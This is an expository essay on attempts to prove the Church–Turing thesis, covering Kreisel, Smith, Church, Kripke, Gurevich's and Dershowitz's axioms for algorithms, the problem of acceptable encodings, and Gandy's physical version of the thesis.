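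Kreisel's argument places a vague notion between two exact ones, and it works because a theorem proves that the two exact notions coincide. Exact bounds on a vague notion are usually less informative. Smith (2013), in *An Introduction to Gödel's Theorems*, gives the example of tallness. Every man over seven feet is tall, and every tall man is over five feet, but many men are between those heights, so the notion remains vague.

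Smith's own version needs less set theory. Leopold Löwenheim and Thoralf Skolem proved that if a first-order argument has a counterexample in any structure, it has one whose objects are natural numbers. A sceptic therefore only has to agree that an argument with a counterexample of this kind is not valid. Smith admits that one must first make the everyday idea of "following" more precise, because everyday usage does not settle whether everything follows from a contradiction, or whether "the cup contains water" implies "the cup contains H₂O". Requiring conclusions to follow "in virtue of form" settles both questions. Everything then follows from a contradiction, but the inference about water is not valid, since "water" and "H₂O" are non-logical words that one may reinterpret separately.

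### Squeezing "effectively calculable"

In a chapter called *Proving the Thesis?*, Smith tries to treat calculability in the same way. The narrow notion is recursiveness, since a person can certainly calculate any recursive function by rule. The wide notion comes from a model that the Soviet mathematicians Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Uspenskii published in 1958.

Turing assumed that the calculator's workspace keeps a fixed shape. Smith objects that people insert extra pages when they need them and throw away old working. In the Kolmogorov–Uspenskii model, the workspace is a network whose shape can change. It can be pictured as cards joined by coloured strings. Each card has one symbol from a finite alphabet and a limited number of strings, each a different colour. The calculator attends to one card and everything within a fixed number of strings of it. In one step, the calculator can replace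 this patch with another by writing new symbols, adding cards and retying strings. The calculator can then shift attention to a card a limited distance away. A finite list of instructions, fixed in advance, determines every step.

Like Turing's B and L, these limits can be arbitrarily large but must be fixed for each algorithm. Smith accepts that procedures with very large limits may be too wild to count as algorithms in the ordinary sense. This is not a problem, because the wide notion only has to include every ordinary algorithm.

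| | Validity | Calculability |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow exact notion | has a formal proof | is recursive |
| Informal notion | valid in virtue of form | effectively calculable |
| Wide exact notion | has no counterexample among the natural numbers | computable on a Kolmogorov–Uspenskii network |
| What closes the gap | the completeness theorem | a proof that networks compute only recursive functions |

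To close the gap in the right-hand column, one encodes the whole state of the network as a number. Each step changes only a limited part of the network, so a program whose loops each run a number of times known before they start can compute each number from the one before. One then searches for the first step at which the procedure has stopped and decodes the answer. All of these operations are recursive, so the function that the procedure computes is recursive too.

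Smith's argument depends on the claim that every effective method fits the network description. This is a stronger assumption than Kreisel's, which was only that the natural numbers are a legitimate interpretation, because it covers every procedure that anyone could devise. Smith defends it by considering how a method could fail to fit. The method might use infinitely many basic symbols, a workspace in which the worker cannot find the way from one place to the next, or steps that take in more and more at once without limit. A person with fixed abilities could not follow any such method. His argument partly answers Dershowitz and Gurevich's doubt about whether strings can encode every structure used in a calculation, since the network can take any shape that such a person could navigate.

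In a 2000 paper that Smith discusses, Robert Black agrees that this would be a rigorous proof if a limited attention span were part of the idea of effective calculation, but he calls that "a rather big 'if'". He asks why, if we already pretend that the calculator never runs out of paper, we should not also pretend that its attention can grow without limit. Smith replies that the two idealisations are different. The amount of paper makes no difference to a worker who deals with one small patch of it at a time, whereas a method with ever larger steps would need a cleverer worker for each larger input.

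What the worker can take in must also be limited because the instructions are finite. Without a limit, there would be infinitely many possible views, and a finite list could not give a separate response to each. It would have to include a general rule for responding to large views, and applying that rule would itself be a calculation that needed breaking into steps. I find this more convincing than the appeal to human weakness. Smith still describes the core of his argument as contentious, and he still relies on Turing's premise about what calculators can do, though in a much weaker form.

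### Church's step-by-step argument

Church had already tried to argue from logic in the 1936 paper in which he proposed the thesis, using what Gandy later named the "step-by-step" argument. In this argument, a function F is effectively calculable if there is a system of symbolic logic in which, for every number m, a theorem of the form F(m) = n can be proved. Church did not choose a particular system, but he required that its rules be effectively calculable operations and that it be possible to list its axioms.

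Once we number the formulas, each rule becomes an operation on numbers. If those operations are recursive, and a recursive procedure lists the axioms, then another recursive procedure can generate all the proofs. To find F(m), we generate proofs until one ends in F(m) = n, and read off n. F is therefore recursive, which is the conclusion Church wanted.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the rules are recursive. Church required only that they be effectively calculable, then wrote that he would "interpret this to mean" that they are recursive. Suppose a system had a rule that permits one to write "machine p never stops on input x" whenever this is true. Every value of the halting function would be provable in it. Church could exclude this rule because nobody knows how to follow it. But someone who doubts the thesis suspects that there may be an undiscovered rule that people can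 follow but that is not recursive. Church's only evidence against this was examples of systems whose rules are recursive.

Sieg called this step the "stumbling block" of the argument and described the reasoning as "semi-circular". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers "semi-circular" too harsh, because Church did not cite his own thesis in support of the step but just gave it too little support. Boker and Dershowitz quote his defence of a parallel argument, in which an algorithm produces a sequence of expressions. Church wrote that it was hard to see how anyone could give "algorithm" an exact meaning without some such interpretation. That may be a good reason to adopt a definition, but it is not evidence that the definition covers every algorithm.

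The argument does show that any counterexample must contain an individual step that is not recursive, because chaining recursive steps together only ever produces recursive functions. In 1939 Hilbert and his colleague Paul Bernays gave a similar account of calculation, using a system in which every formula is an equation. They required the system to satisfy what they called "recursivity conditions", which makes Church's assumption explicit but does not justify it.

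### Turing's argument from logic

Turing avoided the difficulty by choosing a specific logic, Hilbert's version of first-order logic. He described a machine that finds all of the logic's provable formulas, which shows that the logic's rules are mechanical. He then considered a new definition, on which a sequence of digits is computable if the logic proves, for each digit, a statement of what that digit is. Turing proved that the same sequences are computable under this definition as under the one in terms of machines. He said he included the result in case readers found that the new definition had "a greater intuitive appeal".

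By choosing one logic, though, Turing raised the question of whether every calculation can be put into it.

### Kripke's derivation

The American philosopher Saul Kripke took up this question in a paper of 2013, which grew out of talks he had given since 1996. He argued that the Church–Turing thesis is a corollary of the completeness theorem. His derivation has four steps:

1. A calculation is a special kind of mathematical argument, in which the result follows deductively from a finite set of instructions.
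2. One can express the steps of any mathematical argument in first-order logic with a symbol for identity. Kripke calls this "Hilbert's thesis".
3. By the completeness theorem, the result therefore has a formal proof from the instructions.
4. A Turing machine can go through all possible proofs until it finds this one, and print the result.

The third step avoids Church's stumbling block. The person calculating may use any rules, including ones that no logician has thought of. If the conclusion follows from first-order premises, it also has a proof by the standard rules, which a Turing machine can check.

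Addition is a simple example. Let S(x) mean "the number after x", so that 2 is SS0 and 4 is SSSS0. The instructions for adding are two equations, which hold for all x and y:

- (a) x + 0 = x
- (b) x + S(y) = S(x + y)

The calculation of 2 + 2 is then a formal proof with five lines.

| Line | Equation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | SS0 + SS0 = S(SS0 + S0) | (b), with SS0 for x and S0 for y |
| 2 | SS0 + S0 = S(SS0 + 0) | (b), with SS0 for x and 0 for y |
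| 3 | SS0 + 0 = SS0 | (a), with SS0 for x |
| 4 | SS0 + S0 = SSS0 | lines 2 and 3, replacing equals by equals |
| 5 | SS0 + SS0 = SSSS0 | lines 1 and 4, replacing equals by equals |

A machine with no built-in procedure for addition could find this result by brute force. It would generate finite strings of symbols in order of length, check whether each was a proof from (a) and (b), and stop at the first proof whose last line equated SS0 + SS0 with a row of S's followed by 0. It could not stop at a wrong answer, because both equations are true of the natural numbers and the rules preserve truth. The same search works for any two numbers, but it is extremely slow.

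Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no machine can determine, for every first-order formula, whether it is provable. Kripke's machine doesn't need to do this, because it searches only for results that follow from the instructions, and these always have proofs.

Kripke wanted an argument that covers machines as well as people. In *From the Church-Turing Thesis to the First-Order Algorithm Theorem* (2000), a summary of an earlier lecture, he complained that logicians had put too much emphasis on Turing's analysis of the human calculator, and he mentioned Gandy's worry that the analysis doesn't cover computers that do many things at once. Parallel steps cause no trouble for Kripke's derivation. In the Game of Life, for instance, a single first-order sentence can state how every cell's next state depends on its present state and those of its neighbours. The sentence covers the whole grid, however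 many cells change at once.

#### The role of finite instructions

The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that Kripke's first step is not specific to computation. One can describe the successful execution of any instructions as a deduction, even if no calculator could carry them out. For example, the correct output for the instruction "write 1 if machine p stops on input x, and 0 if it does not" follows from the instruction only when combined with a premise about whether p stops.

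If p stops, the premise follows from a description of p and x, by working through the run. If p runs forever, proving this may require further axioms. Poonen's argument about halting implies that no finite list of true first-order premises is enough for every case. We could add each missing fact as a new axiom, but the list would then be infinite, and the same method would let us "calculate" any function by taking its values as axioms. Kripke's derivation therefore depends on a finite list of premises, fixed before the inputs arrive. This requirement also excludes Kalmár's "proof by any correct means", which would let the calculator add new axioms for difficult inputs.

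### What "Hilbert's thesis" assumes

The logician Jon Barwise introduced the name "Hilbert's thesis" in 1977, at Martin Davis's suggestion. Kahle finds no evidence that Hilbert held the thesis. In their textbook, Hilbert and Ackermann favoured second-order logic, in which "all" and "some" can also range over sets of objects. Kahle would prefer the name "First-Order Formalizability Thesis".

In Barwise's version of Hilbert's thesis, first-order provability makes the informal notion of proof precise. Kripke claimed only that the steps of a mathematical argument can be stated in a first-order language, and he noted that for his purposes the claim could be restricted to the steps of computations. Kahle replies that Kripke's version only looks weaker, because Barwise's follows from it by the completeness theorem.

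The evidence for the thesis comes largely from experience. Logicians have translated many ordinary proofs into formal ones, and one can encode practically all of mathematics in ZFC, a first-order theory. Some translations are awkward. Barwise's example is a kind of algebraic system in which, for every element x, adding x to itself some number of times gives zero. These numbers of times are not elements of the system, so a first-order version also needs axioms for the natural numbers. Barwise thought adding them was contrary to the spirit of modern algebra, but it only makes the formal argument longer.

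Kahle distinguishes two versions of the thesis to answer an objection from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which no single formal system can prove all the truths of arithmetic. The theorem is a serious objection to the stronger version, that a single system formalises all mathematical proofs. The weaker version is that every proof can be formalised in some suitable system, which may differ from one proof to the next. Kripke needs only the weaker version, applied to algorithms. Each algorithm can have its own premises, as long as they remain the same for all its inputs.

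### Second-order logic and Rabin's objection

The derivation depends on the restriction to first-order logic. In second-order logic, a single sentence can express the full principle of induction: any set that contains 0, and contains S(x) whenever it contains x, contains every number. This sentence and a few others form a finite list of axioms that only the natural numbers satisfy, apart from differences in the names of the objects. Every truth of arithmetic therefore follows from the list, including every truth about which machines run forever.

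Consequently, no machine can list the valid sentences of second-order logic. For any machine p and input x, exactly one of the sentences "if the axioms hold, p stops on x" and "if the axioms hold, p never stops on x" is valid. A machine that listed all the valid sentences would eventually print one of the two, which would solve the halting problem. Kahle notes that Gödel had already mentioned in 1930 that second-order logic has no complete set of axioms.

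Suppose we read "follows from the instructions" in the second-order sense. The instruction to write 1 if p stops and 0 otherwise, together with the axioms, then implies the right answer in every case. By Kripke's first step, the halting function would count as calculable. The natural response is that nobody could calculate it this way, because a conclusion can follow in second-order logic without a step-by-step derivation. Second-order logic does have proof rules, but they do not prove every valid sentence, and a Turing machine can check the proofs too. To calculate the halting function this way, one would need rules that people can follow but Turing machines cannot.

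The computer scientist Michael Rabin raised this possibility when Kripke lectured in Jerusalem in 2006. According to Boker and Dershowitz, Rabin objected that the argument is circular. A proof must be mechanically checkable, and Kripke assumes that checking proofs is computable. Someone who doubts the Church–Turing thesis can imagine a stronger logic whose proofs could be checked by some effective method but not by any Turing machine.

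The charge of circularity fails for first-order logic itself, since one can write a program that checks its proofs and see that it works without relying on the thesis. The charge has more force against the choice of that logic. If first-order logic was chosen because stronger logics cannot be mechanised, the argument is circular. If it was chosen because every known calculation fits into it, the argument is not circular, but it depends on experience. Rabin said he would be equally surprised by a machine stronger than Turing's and by a notion of computation that first-order logic could not express. For someone who shares that view, the derivation replaces one very plausible claim with another that is about as plausible.

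Earlier in the same lecture, before Rabin spoke, Kripke had asked whether any given program's steps follow from the initial instructions, and whether they can be expressed in ordinary mathematical language formalised in first-order logic. If not, he said, "I don't regard it as a computation at all." If this is taken as a definition, it is open to the objection Kalmár made to Church's definition, that it protects the theorem from counterexamples only by excluding them.

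In his 2000 summary, Kripke made a weaker claim, that the theorem obviously covers all computations known so far. He said that covering all likely future ones requires a further thesis, which he believed all contemporary logicians accept. The remaining assumption is that the results of any method people might ever follow can be deduced from a finite set of first-order premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that Turing might have thought that this, too, could be justified only by an appeal to intuition.

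Still, Kripke assumes less than Turing did. Turing showed how to describe the workings of any of his machines in first-order logic, so a method that respects his limits on the calculator also satisfies Kripke's condition. But Kripke's condition does not limit how much a calculator can see at once or how many symbols can change in one step. A critic who found a rule-governed calculation that broke Turing's limits would still have to show that its results do not follow from any finite list of first-order instructions.

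## Axioms for algorithms and the theorem drawn from them

Gödel rejected Church's first definition of effective calculability. According to a letter from Church to Kleene, he thought one might instead state axioms that "embody the generally accepted properties" of effective calculability and "do something on that basis". The axioms would be plain truths about calculating by rule, and the Church–Turing thesis would follow from them as a theorem. In 1993 the logician Joseph Shoenfield wrote that nobody had yet managed this, "despite strenuous efforts". *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis* (Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) offers four axioms and a theorem labelled "Church's Thesis".

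### Sieg's two conditions

Sieg had already reduced Turing's limits on the human calculator to boundedness and locality. The person recognises only a bounded amount at once and changes only what is in view. In Sieg's formal version, which Boker and Dershowitz describe, each stage of a calculation is a finite set whose members are basic objects or other finite sets built in the same way. The calculator can recognise only the kinds of pattern on a finite list. Each stage contains exactly one largest pattern of a listed kind, and the calculator replaces that pattern and leaves everything else unchanged. A Turing machine can compute anything that such a calculator can.

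These axioms make Turing's argument exact, but they apply only after someone has presented the calculation as a system of nested sets. For calculations on other objects, Sieg calls for "suitable encoding and decoding" but does not settle which encodings are suitable. The logician Yuri Gurevich wanted axioms that apply directly to an algorithm, whatever objects it works on.

### Gurevich's three postulates

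Gurevich (2019) recalls in *Unconstrained Church-Turing Thesis Cannot Possibly Be True* that he was trying to show that a type of abstract program he had invented could imitate every algorithm, not to prove the Church–Turing thesis. In 2000 he published three postulates for "sequential algorithms", meaning the deterministic, step-by-step procedures that logicians had in mind in the 1930s. A "state" in these postulates is a complete snapshot of a calculation. For a Turing machine, the snapshot includes the whole tape and the position of the head as well as the machine's internal state.

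1. Sequential time. An algorithm has a collection of states, some of which are initial states, and a rule that takes each state to at most one next state.
2. Abstract state. Each state is a structure in the logician's sense, a collection of objects with a meaning for each symbol in a fixed, finite vocabulary. A step can change what the symbols mean but cannot add or remove objects. If we swap the objects for others and keep all the relations between them, the algorithm proceeds in the same way.
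3. Bounded exploration. There is a fixed, finite list of expressions such that, if two states give every expression on the list the same value, the algorithm makes the same changes to both states.

Gurevich (2025), in *Basic interactive algorithms*, says that the first two postulates occurred to him right away and the third took him years.

Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers satisfies all three. The objects are the natural numbers, the two truth values, and an object that stands for "undefined". Three symbols, a, b and d, can change value. At the start, a and b are the two given numbers, with a at least as large as b, and d is undefined. Every step follows the same instruction: if b > 0, give a the value of b and, simultaneously, give b the remainder from dividing a by b; otherwise, give d the value of a. The run ends when d equals a, and d is then the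 answer.

| | a | b | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 84 | 30 | undefined |
| After step 1 | 30 | 24 | undefined |
| After step 2 | 24 | 6 | undefined |
| After step 3 | 6 | 0 | undefined |
| After step 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Each state has at most one successor, as the first postulate requires. If we replace every number with a row of that many strokes and adjust the operations to match, the method goes through the same steps, so it satisfies the second postulate. For the third postulate, the list of expressions is a, b, d, 0, "b > 0" and "the remainder from dividing a by b". Their values determine what the next step changes, however large the numbers are.

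Bounded exploration is a looser limit than Turing's restriction on how far a calculator can shift attention. A program may read the memory cell whose address is the value of a, however far away that cell is, because the single expression memory(a) identifies it. The postulate does exclude steps that examine more as the input grows. Dershowitz and Gurevich give the example of a single instruction that sets n to a tower of powers whose height depends on n. The expression needed would get longer as n grows. A program can still calculate the tower, but only with a loop of many steps.

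### From the postulates to a program

Gurevich proved that every process satisfying the three postulates behaves, step for step, like an abstract state machine. Such a machine is a program with finitely many instructions. Each instruction gives some expression a new value if certain expressions are equal and certain others are not. At each step, the program carries out every instruction whose conditions hold.

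The proof depends on combining the second and third postulates. Assume that the list includes the parts of each expression on it. Suppose that a step writes an object x that is not the value of any listed expression. If a new object y replaces x and nothing else changes, the listed expressions keep their values. The third postulate then requires the step to write x again, but the second requires it to write y. This contradiction shows that a step can write only objects that are values of listed expressions.

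A similar exchange shows that what the algorithm does depends only on which of the listed values are equal. A finite list has only finitely many patterns of equality, so a finite table with an entry for each pattern can describe the whole algorithm.

A rule that outputs 1 if the input is the number of a machine that halts, and 0 otherwise, shows why both postulates are necessary. The third postulate alone would permit this rule, since two states with the same input would change in the same way. The second postulate excludes it because, if the vocabulary provides only the input, the output, 0, 1 and equality, swapping two numbers other than 0 and 1 makes no difference to the structure. The algorithm must therefore treat a machine that halts and one that does not in the same way.

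In *A more abstract bounded exploration postulate* (2022), Gurevich and Yavorskaya gave a more abstract form of the third postulate and proved it equivalent to the original, given the other two. *Exact Exploration* (2024) proves that the imitating program never has to apply an operation to more values than the original algorithm does. This matters when some operations have no result for some values.

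### The fourth postulate

Euclid also applied his method to lengths. If two lengths have a common measure, the method finds the greatest one, and if they do not, it runs forever. This version also satisfies the three postulates, but nobody could carry it out exactly with pencil and paper, because writing down a length may take infinitely many digits. So the postulates cover algorithms in general, not just effective ones. *Means-fit effectivity* (2020) defends this generality by arguing that the initial states of some engineering algorithms are not at all tidy.

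The three postulates are too general to prove the Church–Turing thesis by themselves. Suppose the vocabulary includes a symbol h, where h(n) is 1 if Turing machine n stops when given its own number as input, and 0 otherwise. Consider the algorithm that sets the output to h(input) and then stops. It takes one step, and the expressions "input", "output" and "h(input)" are enough to satisfy the third postulate. The algorithm therefore satisfies all three postulates, yet it computes a function that no Turing machine can compute.

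Dershowitz and Gurevich close the gap with a postulate about initial states. An algorithm may start with zero, the operation of adding one, addition, subtraction, multiplication, integer division, comparisons between numbers, and the usual logical operations on truth values. Every symbol whose value can change starts undefined, apart from the inputs. Each choice of inputs also has only one initial state, if we ignore the identity of the objects. Otherwise a designer could store the answer for each input in its initial state.

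Euclid's method for numbers passes this test. The remainder from dividing a by b is a − b × (a ÷ b), so the first step in the table sets b to 84 − 30 × 2 = 24.

The theorem is that an algorithm satisfying all four postulates computes only recursive functions. By Gurevich's result, some abstract state machine imitates the algorithm, so the algorithm has a finite program. At the start, the only changeable values that are defined are the inputs. Each step fills in or alters a limited number of values, so a finite list can record all the defined ones at any stage. After two steps of the run above, the list is a = 24, b = 6. An ordinary computer program can keep this list and carry out each step by looking up the values it needs, doing the arithmetic, checking which conditions hold, and recording the new values. Ordinary programs compute only recursive functions, so the algorithm's function is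 recursive.

Conversely, every recursive function is computable by a machine with a few counters that it can raise by one, lower by one and test for zero, and such machines satisfy the four postulates.

If h is among the starting operations, most of this proof still works, because the program and the list of values at each stage are still finite. The simulation fails when the ordinary program has to compute h(n), which no ordinary program can do for every n. Dershowitz and Gurevich proved that algorithms with extra starting operations compute exactly the functions that are recursive relative to those operations. Starting operations that are already recursive therefore add no power, while adding h gives the algorithms the same power as Turing machines with an oracle for h.

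### A notation that solves the halting problem

So far the fourth postulate covers only arithmetic, but people also calculate with strings, lists and matrices. Dershowitz and Gurevich therefore extended it to allow other objects, provided that some encoding turns the objects into numbers and all the starting operations into recursive functions. The function that takes ordinary numbers to their codes must also be recursive. Without this last condition, a contrived encoding could make an uncomputable function easy to compute.

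Boker and Dershowitz (2008), in *The Church-Turing Thesis over Arbitrary Domains*, give an example in which the halting problem becomes a check for even numbers. Let "machine n halts" mean that machine n stops when started on its own number. No Turing machine can decide for every n whether machine n halts. Infinitely many machines halt, and infinitely many do not.

Go through the machines in their usual order. Give those that halt the new numerals 0, 2, 4 and so on, and give the others the new numerals 1, 3, 5 and so on. Every whole number then has exactly one new numeral. The list might begin like this, with made-up facts about which machines halt:

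| Usual number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the machine halt? | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| New numeral | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

To find out whether machine 4 halts, we check whether its new numeral, 5, is even. A Turing machine with two working states can do that, so it "solves" the halting problem in this notation.

However, no Turing machine can add one in this notation. In the made-up case, adding one turns 1 into 0, 0 into 2, 2 into 3, 3 into 5, and 5 into 4. Suppose a Turing machine A added one correctly for every numeral. We could then build a machine that takes a number n in the usual notation, starts from the new numeral for 0, and runs A n times to produce the new numeral for n. By checking whether that numeral is even, the machine would determine whether machine n halts. No Turing machine can do this for every n, so A does not exist.

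Even a simple notation can make a problem unsolvable by a Turing machine. Casanova and Santini (2017), in *On the relation between representations and computability*, consider two binary numbers written outwards from the machine's starting square, one to the left and one to the right, with their last digits nearest the middle. The symbol 0 also fills the unused tape. No Turing machine can then test whether the numbers are equal. If it output "equal" after s steps on two copies of the same number, it would have read no more than about s digits on either side. It would therefore still output "equal" if we changed a digit farther out in one of the numbers. Marking the end of each number makes the test possible.

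### Which notations are acceptable?

The obvious remedy, allowing only effective encodings, relies on the notion of effectiveness that the thesis is supposed to explain. The logician Richard Montague pointed this out in 1960, and Rescorla's charge of circularity rests on the same difficulty. Casanova and Santini go further, saying that it is meaningless to call an encoding computable or uncomputable because Turing machines work only on symbols, whereas an encoding connects symbols with something else.

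In a 1982 paper that Boker and Dershowitz quote, Shapiro considered the two simplest ways to avoid choosing a notation. If a function must be computable in every notation, only rather trivial functions qualify. If it need only be computable in at least one notation, every yes-or-no function qualifies, by the trick with even and odd numerals. Shapiro suggested that a person should be able to write any given number in an acceptable notation and tell which number a given numeral stands for, but he admitted that these conditions were vague. Rescorla finds Shapiro's account not general enough and thinks the circularity is unavoidable.

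Some functions are uncomputable however we rename the objects they act on. Boker and Dershowitz describe one that moves the objects round in closed loops, where the lengths of the loops are exactly the numbers of the machines that never halt. Renaming the objects does not change these lengths, so if a machine could compute the function under some renaming, we could list the machines that never halt by following every loop until it closed. We can list those that do halt by running all the machines side by side. Every machine would eventually appear on one of the two lists, which would solve the halting problem.

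### Comparing whole models

Boker and Dershowitz avoid this problem by comparing entire models of computation instead of single functions. Model A is at least as powerful as model B if a single encoding turns every function that B computes into a function that A computes. The notation with even and odd numerals does not make Turing machines more powerful by this standard, because machines that use it can compute the halting function but can no longer add one.

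Comparing whole models can still give anomalous results. A machine with only two counters cannot compute 2ⁿ when it starts with n in a counter. But if we represent each number n by 2ⁿ, two-counter machines can simulate all the recursive functions. By this comparison, they are equivalent in power to the recursive functions, even though they compute strictly fewer functions without the encoding.

Boker and Dershowitz proved that no encoding lets Turing machines compute all the recursive functions and also a function that is not recursive. Suppose some encoding did, and call the non-recursive function g. Since adding one is recursive, a Turing machine could do it in this encoding. It could then find the code for any ordinary number n by starting with the code for 0 and adding one n times. Next it could compute the code for g(n) and count up from 0 again until it reached that code. This would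 give g(n) in the usual notation, so g would be recursive, which contradicts the assumption.

They use the same idea to define a notation for numbers as effective if a Turing machine can add one in it. This definition presupposes Turing computability, so it cannot form part of a noncircular argument for the thesis. But the comparison of models allows every encoding, so it does not need the definition. The comparison gives the thesis a definite meaning for models that work on strings, trees or anything else one can list, but it does not answer Rescorla's objection about what it means to compute a single function on numbers.

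### A fourth postulate without recursiveness

The wider version of Dershowitz and Gurevich's fourth postulate is open to a charge of circularity too, because it uses the word "recursive" to say what an effective algorithm may start with. Boker and Dershowitz's version does not. Their initial state contains, besides the input:

- a finite set of symbols that gives every object exactly one name;
- a finite amount of further data;
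- operations that algorithms satisfying the postulates can already compute from simpler beginnings.

For the natural numbers, the symbols 0 and S are enough, since they give the names 0, S0, SS0 and so on. Binary trees need a symbol for the empty tree and another for joining two trees. *The Generic Model of Computation* (2012) also requires one name for each object.

Without this requirement, an object could have several names, and an initial state could encode infinitely many facts about which names coincide. For example, P(n) and Q(n) might name the same object exactly when machine n halts. An algorithm could then solve the halting problem by testing whether the two were equal. For a similar reason, Boker and Dershowitz do not give algorithms a ready-made test for equality. An algorithm has to build one by working through the names.

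They proved that models satisfying the first three postulates and this one are no more powerful than Turing machines. They later showed that their version, Dershowitz and Gurevich's, and another by the computer scientist Wolfgang Reisig all yield the same notion of effectiveness. The circularity is therefore a defect of wording, and removing it does not change what the theorem covers.

### Whether the axioms only move the thesis

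The Church–Turing thesis follows from the theorem only if every effective method satisfies the four postulates, so a critic can accept the theorem and still doubt the thesis, as with Turing's argument. In their 2022 survey, Boker and Dershowitz report the complaint that such a proof merely "moves the goalpost". *ASMs and Operational Algorithmic Completeness of Lambda Calculus* (2010) even calls the claim that every sequential algorithm satisfies the first three postulates "Gurevich's sequential Thesis".

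Defenders reply that every proof starts from axioms. One can also ask whether the axioms of ZFC fully capture the idea of a set, yet few people conclude that set theory contains no proofs. This is a fair answer to anyone who objects to unproved premises in general. But a mathematician can derive a theorem from ZFC without deciding whether its axioms match a prior idea of a set. The Church–Turing thesis is about what people can do by following rules, so a proof of it is only as convincing as the case that its postulates hold for everything people do in this way.

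The case for the postulates is strong, though it isn't mathematical. The first requires little more than that calculation proceed in definite steps. To support the second, Dershowitz and Gurevich cite mathematicians' long experience of describing every kind of static mathematical object as a structure, and detailed descriptions of programming languages such as C and Java in the same terms. The third makes exact what Kleene and Kolmogorov had both required informally, that the method be completely describable in advance and that each step have limited complexity. None of the postulates refers to eyesight, paper or squares, so they cover more than Turing's premises do.

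The axioms also make disagreement more precise, because anyone who believes in an effective method for computing a non-recursive function must say which postulate the method breaks. Kalmár's changing methods and Gödel's growing mind would both break the third, because no list of expressions fixed in advance would cover all their steps. Boker and Dershowitz point out that each postulate is necessary, since dropping any one of them allows models that compute more than Turing machines. Without the first, for example, a procedure might go through infinitely many steps, list every machine that halts, and only then process its input.

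The quantum computing researcher Peter Shor raised a different objection in an online discussion. He noted that the axioms cover neither probabilistic nor quantum computation, so he thought they "are actually false in the real world", although he expected the thesis to be true. Gurevich replies that Shor has the physical thesis in mind, whereas the 2008 theorem concerns the deterministic methods that Church and Turing discussed. The reply seems right, since the 2008 paper explicitly excludes probabilistic methods. Gurevich would also describe a probabilistic algorithm as a deterministic one that gets its random choices from outside, because instructions alone cannot make them.

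### Algorithms that nobody has invented yet

Shor's objection raises the question of whether a wider thesis holds for algorithms of every kind, including future ones. Gurevich argued in 2019 that no such thesis can be true. He begins by noting that the notion of an algorithm keeps expanding, much as "number" came to include complex numbers and infinite ordinals. This is a reason to be wary of claims about all algorithms, but it doesn't refute the wider thesis. The paper is a dialogue, and the other speaker points out that some properties might hold through every expansion.

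Gurevich also considers large pieces of real software, such as compilers, which translate programs into instructions for a particular computer. A compiler rejects any program that is too long, so it computes a finite function, and every finite function is recursive. The thesis is true in such cases but, he says, uninteresting.

His main argument is about Google Translate. Suppose every request carries a unique label, so that the same English sentence can have different translations at different times. If the service runs forever, the labelled requests and their Russian translations make up an infinite function, which the service computes in practice. But a Turing machine that computed it would have to "know" the slang that English and Russian speakers will invent, a requirement Gurevich's other speaker calls absurd.

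This does not prove that the function is uncomputable. A Turing machine can have the right values in its table without anyone having foreseen them. If the service ever stopped changing, some Turing machine could store the finitely many earlier translations in its table and compute the whole function. Gurevich's argument requires the changes to continue forever and never settle into a computable pattern.

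Even if they do, the new slang comes from people, not from the program. Cockshott and Michaelson's reply about interactive computers therefore applies here too. If we count the training data and the updates as input, each translation is the result of an ordinary computation.

Gurevich expected opponents to say that the training data and the changing program disqualify Google Translate as an algorithm. He thinks these objections will become less convincing as people get used to such systems. He says that people may instead decide that it makes no sense to imagine the service running forever, but that the wider thesis would then be meaningless, and so still not true. But this is largely a prediction about how people will use the words "effectively computable". In their 2022 survey, Boker and Dershowitz restrict the thesis to what a person can compute, with or without machinery, by following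 rules laid down in advance, so a service whose rules change after the calculation has begun is not a counterexample to their version.

In 2025 Gurevich still held that the wider thesis cannot be true. He had earlier said he expected proofs for certain well-understood kinds of algorithm, including quantum circuits. He also doubted that anyone had formulated the physical thesis convincingly, and noted that Gandy's early attempt did not cover distributed computing, in which separate machines work together.

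## Gandy's theorem about physical machines

In 1980 Gandy tried to prove a claim he called Thesis M: "What can be calculated by a machine is computable." Turing's argument does not establish this, because it relies on the limits of a human clerk, which a machine need not share. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Gandy wrote that it is "by no means obvious" that these limits apply to mechanical devices, and that Turing never claimed they did.

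Church, Turing and Post were all analysing what people can do by rule, so the agreement between their early definitions of computability is evidence about people and doesn't settle what machines can compute. In 1980 the computer scientist Allen Newell took this agreement as evidence that every general notion of a machine leads to the same functions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests is a fallacy. The halting problem doesn't limit all machinery either, since some other kind of device might solve it for Turing machines.

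### Three strengths of the physical thesis

In 1985 the physicists Stephen Wolfram and David Deutsch independently proposed principles about physics and named them after Church and Turing. Wolfram's principle is that universal computers, which can run any program, can simulate any physical system, because no physically realisable system has greater computational power. Deutsch's principle is that some universal machine, working by finite means, can perfectly simulate every finite system that could physically exist.

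Deutsch did not think a Turing machine could be the machine in his principle. In classical physics a particle's position varies continuously, but a Turing machine moves between separate states, so it cannot match every position exactly. He described a universal quantum computer instead and said, without proof, that it could be the machine in his principle.

Later versions usually replace perfect simulation with simulation to any accuracy one cares to specify. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini also separated "modest" claims about computers from "bold" claims about physical systems in general. Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computability Theses*, add a "super-bold" form:

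- Modest: a Turing machine can compute every function that any physical computing system computes.
- Bold: a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified accuracy.
- Super-bold: a Turing machine can answer every question about the physical behaviour of any system, including questions about its whole future.

The super-bold thesis implies the bold one, which implies the modest one. The modest thesis, which is about devices, is the physical Church–Turing thesis in its usual sense.

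Suppose no Turing machine could predict the orbit of some planet, even approximately. This would refute the bold thesis, but it would refute the modest thesis only if the planet were computing something. Piccinini thinks planets do not compute, but the philosopher Itamar Pitowsky counted every physical process as a computation, which removes the difference between the two theses.

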